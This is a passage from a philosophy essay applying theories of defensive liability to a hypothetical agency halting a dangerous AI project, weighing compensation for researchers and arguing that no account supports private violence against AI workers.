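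| Researcher | Responsibility | Culpability | Moral status | Thomson | Frowe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Liable to some harm? | Not liable? | Not liable? | Liable? | Liable? |
| Careless | Liable | Not liable? | Liable | Liable? | Liable |
| Gambler | Liable | Liable? | Liable | Liable? | Liable |
| Racer | Liable? | Not liable | Not liable | Liable? | Not liable? |
| Unwitting contributor | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable? | Not liable |

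Only the gambler is liable on every account in the table. If the racer's evidence pointed the other way, she would be liable on the moral-status account and on Frowe's view, and perhaps on the culpability account.

The verdicts assume a real catastrophe. Someone deciding whether to stop a project knows only how likely a catastrophe is, and may have good reason to stop the project even if no one is liable.

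### A halt that costs $110 million

Suppose a government agency has the legal power to halt dangerous AI projects. Good evidence indicates that one project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone alive, about 8 billion people. Halting it would cost $110 million. Its investors would lose $60 million, 300 employees would lose $100,000 each, and hospitals that had ordered the system would lose $20 million.

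The halt would prevent 8 million expected deaths and cause a loss of $110 million, which is less than $14 per death prevented. If a life is worth $5 million, that loss is as bad as 22 deaths. If a lesser-evil justification requires the good to be a thousand times greater than the harm, the halt has to prevent at least 22,000 deaths, and it would prevent about 360 times that many. This justification doesn't depend on anyone being liable, so it is available on every account.

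But this calculation assumes that the halt removes the danger. If a rival would almost certainly build the same system, the halt might remove only 1% of the risk, preventing 80,000 expected deaths. That would still justify the financial loss, but it would not justify the halt if the system would also have helped doctors save 100,000 people in the meantime. The agency therefore has to know what rivals would do and what benefits would be lost, as well as how great the danger is.

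Some people might not want the agency's protection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers think we may not defend someone who validly refuses to be defended. Jonathan Parry's version of this view does not count the benefit to those who refuse. Suppose nine people in ten refuse because they want advanced AI soon. The agency could then count only 800,000 expected deaths, still far more than 22,000. Refusals from people who had never heard about the risk might also be invalid.

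Frowe's work suggests that the agency may even have a duty to act. In the trolley case, most philosophers who have considered the question think the bystander may divert the trolley but need not, because she can't be morally required to kill the workman. Frowe argues instead that if diverting it is justified and requires no sacrifice from the bystander, the ordinary duty to rescue people applies. Her opponents' reason for making the choice optional is much weaker when the agency only has to impose a financial loss.

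The halt must also be necessary, and the agency may be to blame for having no gentler option. Suppose a man who could stop an attacker with either a Taser or a gun destroys the Taser and then shoots. Jonas Haeg argues that such a choice makes defence harder to justify against a blameless attacker, but not against a culpable one. If the government closed its testing office last year to save money, it may now have no way to check the system except by halting the project. On Haeg's view, the careful researcher could object to the halt on this ground, but a culpable gambler could not. With so many lives at stake, the objection would not make the halt wrong, but it would strengthen her claim to compensation.

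### Who has a claim to compensation

Researchers who are not liable to their losses probably have a claim to compensation, which liable researchers do not have. The hospitals have a claim whether or not the researchers are liable.

The choice of account makes little difference to the total compensation owed. Suppose the agency halts 1,000 projects like this one, each on evidence of a 1 in 1,000 risk. The halts cost $110 billion and prevent one catastrophe on average. The 999 teams whose projects would not have caused a catastrophe are not liable. If the government compensated everyone, only about 0.1% of the money would go to a project whose staff might have been liable, and nobody would ever know which project that was.

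The choice of account matters more when the evidence is stronger. If each project had a 1 in 2 chance of causing a catastrophe, about half of the compensation would go to people who are liable on some accounts.

Compensating everyone for a single halt would cost each of the 8 billion people it protects less than one and a half cents, or each of 100 million taxpayers $1.10. It seems unfair to make 300 employees bear losses that the rest of the world could share so easily. But if the government paid firms the profits they had hoped for, investors could fund dangerous projects knowing that the public would cover their losses. Repaying only wages and money already spent would avoid much of this problem.

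Existing law would probably treat the losses unequally. Schauer (2024), a legal scholar, observes that governments routinely pay for property they rightfully take but typically pay nothing to people whose free speech or other constitutional rights they rightfully restrict. He suggests that this may be an anomaly that needs repair. Under existing law, an agency that seized a firm's computers might have to pay for them, while one that forbade a researcher to publish her methods would owe her nothing. The second loss could easily be worse, since the firm can buy new computers but the researcher may have spent ten years on the work.

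### Whether the people who lose may resist

A person who is liable to a harm may not resist or use force against the people defending others from her (counter-defence). It is much less clear what a person who is not liable may do.

Philosophers discuss this with another version of the trolley case. The bystander is about to divert the trolley, which will save five people and kill the workman. The workman can throw a grenade that will destroy the switch and kill the bystander, and the five will then die. The bystander is justified in diverting the trolley, but the workman has a right not to be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views of what he may do:

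- Uwe Steinhoff and others think that the bystander is liable because she threatens someone's right, even though she has a justification. Those who hold this view typically think that the workman may kill her.
- Quong thinks she is not liable. The workman may still kill her to save himself, at least if this doesn't stop the five from being saved.
- McMahan thinks the workman may not kill her. He may save himself by harmlessly jamming the switch, although the five will then die.
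- Frowe thinks he may not even jam the switch, because morality can't require the bystander to divert the trolley and also permit the workman to prevent it.

These views give little support to a researcher who wants to defy the agency. The workman is trying to save his life, whereas she would be trying to save $100,000. If she hid a copy of the system from the inspectors and kept working, she would bring back a risk equivalent to 8 million deaths. On Steinhoff's view, the inspectors might be liable to some defensive harm, but injuring a person to protect a year's pay would be disproportionate.

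A claim to compensation doesn't imply a right to resist. When the government demolishes a house to build a road, the owner is entitled to payment but may not stop the bulldozers by force. Similarly, the researcher may not resist the halt by force, but she can appeal to a court, publish her reasons for thinking the system safe, and claim compensation. These responses are open to her on every account, and they don't restore the danger while the halt is in force.

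Suppose the agency closes the project permanently even though it knows that a two-week test would remove the danger. On McMahan's internalist view of necessity, even the careless researcher isn't liable to this unnecessary closure. This seems to imply that she may fight back, and that the gunman on the cliff may fight back if his victim shoots him instead of using the parachute.

McMahan and Draper reply that the gunman is more responsible than his victim for the fact that someone must suffer. But the victim decided to shoot when he could have jumped. A more promising reply is that the gunman keeps his right but may not use force to protect it, because he created the danger. This reply fits the careless researcher well. She could ask a court to overturn the closure, but she couldn't obstruct the inspectors.

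Joanna Firth and Quong offer a different explanation of why unnecessary harm wrongs even a culpable person. They think everyone has a humanitarian right not to be seriously harmed when others could easily avoid it, and that nobody can forfeit this right, because it protects urgent needs. This right might protect a researcher from a penalty that left her unable to afford medical treatment, though it probably wouldn't protect the value of her share options.

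### Permission to favour one's own life

Quong has another explanation of why we may defend ourselves against people who are not liable. In an interview, Public Ethics Radio's *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), he says that Falling Person can't violate a right, any more than a boulder can, so she has not lost any right of her own. But he believes that morality allows people to give their own lives some priority, so the man below her may save himself even though this infringes her right.

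This is also why Quong lets both the pedestrian and the Conscientious Driver defend themselves. On his view, bystanders don't gain this permission because their own lives aren't at stake. On McMahan's view, bystanders may intervene, but only to protect the pedestrian.

One objection is that the permission allows too much. If I may kill an innocent person to survive, it seems that I could also use a bystander as a shield or eat a baby to avoid starving. Quong answers with a distinction from the philosopher Warren Quinn. *Eliminative* harm removes someone whose presence endangers you, leaving you only as well off as you would have been without her. *Opportunistic* harm uses someone as a resource. You would survive if the falling person weren't there, but you would be no safer without the bystander, because you need his body to stop the bullet. Quong thinks that opportunistic harm is much worse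 and that the permission doesn't cover it.

This limit excludes the shield and the baby, but does not clearly exclude the man on the narrow bridge. The fugitive would escape if the bridge were empty, so toppling the man looks eliminative, yet almost everyone thinks it is wrong. Quong and Seth Lazar have proposed further limits, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their verdicts still conflict with common opinion in many cases. McMahan does not rely on the permission and accepts that we may not kill the falling person, unless perhaps she would unavoidably die soon anyway.

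The dispute hardly matters for the $110 million halt. The agency acts for everyone, so an inspector who gave extra weight to her own family's safety would be abusing her position. She doesn't need to give it extra weight, because the lesser-evil justification is enough. The permission doesn't help justify the researcher's resistance either, since the halt doesn't endanger her life.

There has to be a limit on how much extra weight a person may give his own life. Suppose a patient will die without a drug that the project was designing, and he could deceive the inspectors into letting the work continue. He would be favouring his own life over preventing 8 million expected deaths, and a permission that allowed this would be far too generous.

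### Whether a victim's innocence is enough

Lang (2017), in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, argues that to explain why a victim may defend herself, we should begin with the fact that she is not liable to be harmed. Lang thinks philosophers have mistakenly concentrated on the attacker, looking for something that makes the attacker liable.

His argument uses a stone that is rolling towards a man called Sly, who can save himself by destroying it. It goes roughly like this:

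1. A stone has no duties, so its movements are not impermissible. It has no rights either, so they are not permissible.
2. Sly may destroy the stone. So defence can be permissible even when the threat is not impermissible.
3. Falling Person isn't acting, so her fall is also neither permissible nor impermissible.
4. The fact that she does nothing impermissible therefore can't show that the person below must let her kill him.

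Opponents will say that she matters morally and the stone doesn't. Lang agrees but replies that the person below matters too, which leaves a tie. McMahan suggests that it is better for the person below to let himself die than to kill. Lang rejects this because she will kill him if he does nothing. Lang thinks the tie breaks in favour of the person below because he has done nothing to endanger anyone. His rights protect his interests and normally permit him to defend them.

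Lang calls anyone who threatens such a person *broadly liable*, whether or not she has wronged him. This liability follows from the victim's innocence, so even the stone is broadly liable. A bystander threatens nobody and is not broadly liable, so the victim may not use her as a shield.

The person who falls has not endangered anyone by choice either, and it isn't obvious why her innocence should count for less. Lang answers that she is the one who poses the threat. Many people will accept that, but this answer gives great importance to who happens to be falling, which is what McMahan and Otsuka object to in Thomson's account.

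If Lang is right, a verdict of "not liable" in the table doesn't leave the people at risk defenceless. An agency could defend people who have endangered nobody without first finding out how careful a researcher was. It is less clear how far this extends to researchers who only contribute to a threat that others will carry out. Lang treats the person on the bridge as someone we may not kill, but he admits that others might classify her as an indirect threat.

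Broad liability also has fewer consequences than liability in McMahan's sense. Lang's argument concerns when we may defend ourselves, not whether we owe the other person anything afterwards. If broad liability implies no wrongdoing, it seems a poor reason to refuse the careful researcher compensation.

### Projects that only look dangerous

Nearly all the teams in the 1,000 halted projects threatened nobody, so it matters whether people can lose any rights just by seeming dangerous. Most theories of liability deal with this in a sentence or two. Quong and McMahan each take a position but say little about why. Bolinger points out that Quong, in a footnote, extends liability to anyone responsible for making others reasonably believe that she is about to violate someone's rights. McMahan stipulates that if a person is fully responsible for seeming to pose a threat, the apparent victim doesn't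 become liable by attacking her.

Clark goes further and holds that a bluffer keeps the right not to be harmed but loses the benefits that usually come with it. He extends this to someone who tries to shoot a victim with a jammed gun. Both lose the permission to fight back and the claim to defensive help from others, as well as the standing to complain and to claim compensation.

Suppose that three firms have systems that are in fact safe, and that the agency halts all of them.

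The first firm resembles the bluffer, because it told investors that its model could shut down a country's power grid, knowing that this was false. The agency believed the firm, and on Clark's view the firm can't complain or ask for the $110 million.

The second firm found an ambiguous test result, published it and invited outsiders to investigate. It also gave the agency a reason to act, but reporting a worrying result honestly is not culpable. The firm should receive full compensation, because otherwise other firms would learn to keep such results to themselves.

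The third firm sincerely thinks its system has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people, and it has no adequate reason for taking that risk. In fact the system is harmless. The firm resembles the man with the jammed gun, except that he wants to kill someone and the firm does not. If the comparison is close enough, the firm also has no claim to compensation.

A right still seems to constrain people who know the truth, even after its holder has lost the power to complain, to resist and to claim compensation. If the agency discovered that the first firm had been lying about the power grid, it would have to lift the halt. It could not keep the project closed to teach the firm a lesson.

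The government could use Clark's distinction to decide whom to pay. It will never know which of the 1,000 projects was lethal, but it can find out how each firm behaved by reading its documents and interviewing its staff. It could then pay the careful firms in full and refuse to pay the reckless ones, without declaring that anyone had been a real threat.

### Why no account supports private violence

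In April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of an AI company's chief executive, and a man accused of the attack appeared in court in July (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). None of the accounts of liability supports such an attack or any other private violence against people who work on AI.

Even if a person is liable, harming her must still be necessary and proportionate. No one has shown that any actual AI project would cause a catastrophe. If the evidence supported a 1 in 1,000 risk, then in 999 cases out of 1,000 an attacker would be harming people who threatened nobody. He would also be relying on his own reading of incomplete evidence, with no court or independent expert to check it.

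Governments can still pass laws, regulators can order tests, courts can hear lawsuits, and employees can publish warnings, as more than a thousand did in July. These lawful methods may be slow, but that doesn't make violence necessary, especially when violence wouldn't work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), who thinks that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, makes this last point at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that no single researcher, executive or company is essential to AI development. If one disappeared, others would buy the same chips and make the same discoveries a few months later. He compares violence against AI companies to a parent killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however sure the parent was that the child would die.

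If he is right, harming an individual also fails the test of proportionality, because there is no benefit to weigh against the injury. The attack could also hurt relatives, neighbours and firefighters, who are not liable on any account. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that attacks would increase the danger because frightened executives would hurry, laboratories would cancel outside audits for security reasons, and governments would stop listening to people who warn about AI. No data support these predictions, and one commenter objected that supporters of violence were unlikely to come forward and dispute them. But the burden of proof falls on anyone who proposes to hurt people, and there is no good evidence that violence would make anyone safer.

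Quong's permission to favour one's own life doesn't change this, even though a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody an uninvolved stranger, and so might seem to let anyone act in self-defence. The permission covers only harm that is necessary to save one's life from a real threat. It is also a permission to *eliminate* a danger, and injuring a researcher would leave her system, her colleagues and her rivals in place.

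Some philosophers defend resistance that is bound to fail. In one of their examples, a man surrounded by a gang shoots one or two of its members, although the rest will certainly kill him. Many people think he acts permissibly, perhaps because he is defending his honour or protesting against the wrong. An attack on an AI researcher is very different. The gang is unmistakably trying to murder the man and nobody can help him, whereas the researcher may be harmless, doesn't want to hurt anyone, and works in a country with courts and elections.

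An attacker who claimed to defend humanity would be acting without its consent, and many people would refuse his help, including most of those who share his fears. Yudkowsky writes that leaders of the movement to prevent extinction are begging their followers not to be violent. He also cites statistics suggesting that non-violent movements are more likely to achieve their aims, at least in countries with functioning police. Some of his readers doubt those statistics, since successful movements may conceal the violence they used. Yudkowsky's main argument doesn't depend on them, because even a movement that benefited from violence could not stop AI everywhere by attacking individuals.

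Yudkowsky supports the use of force by states. He wants an international treaty that would confine the most powerful AI chips to a limited number of supervised data centres, with military action as a last resort against a country that broke it. He thinks this differs from private violence because a law can tell people in advance what it forbids, and they can avoid force by obeying it. He says the executive whose home was attacked should have nothing to fear beyond this kind of lawful force. A researcher under such a law could argue against the rules and, if she lost, stay safe by stopping work.
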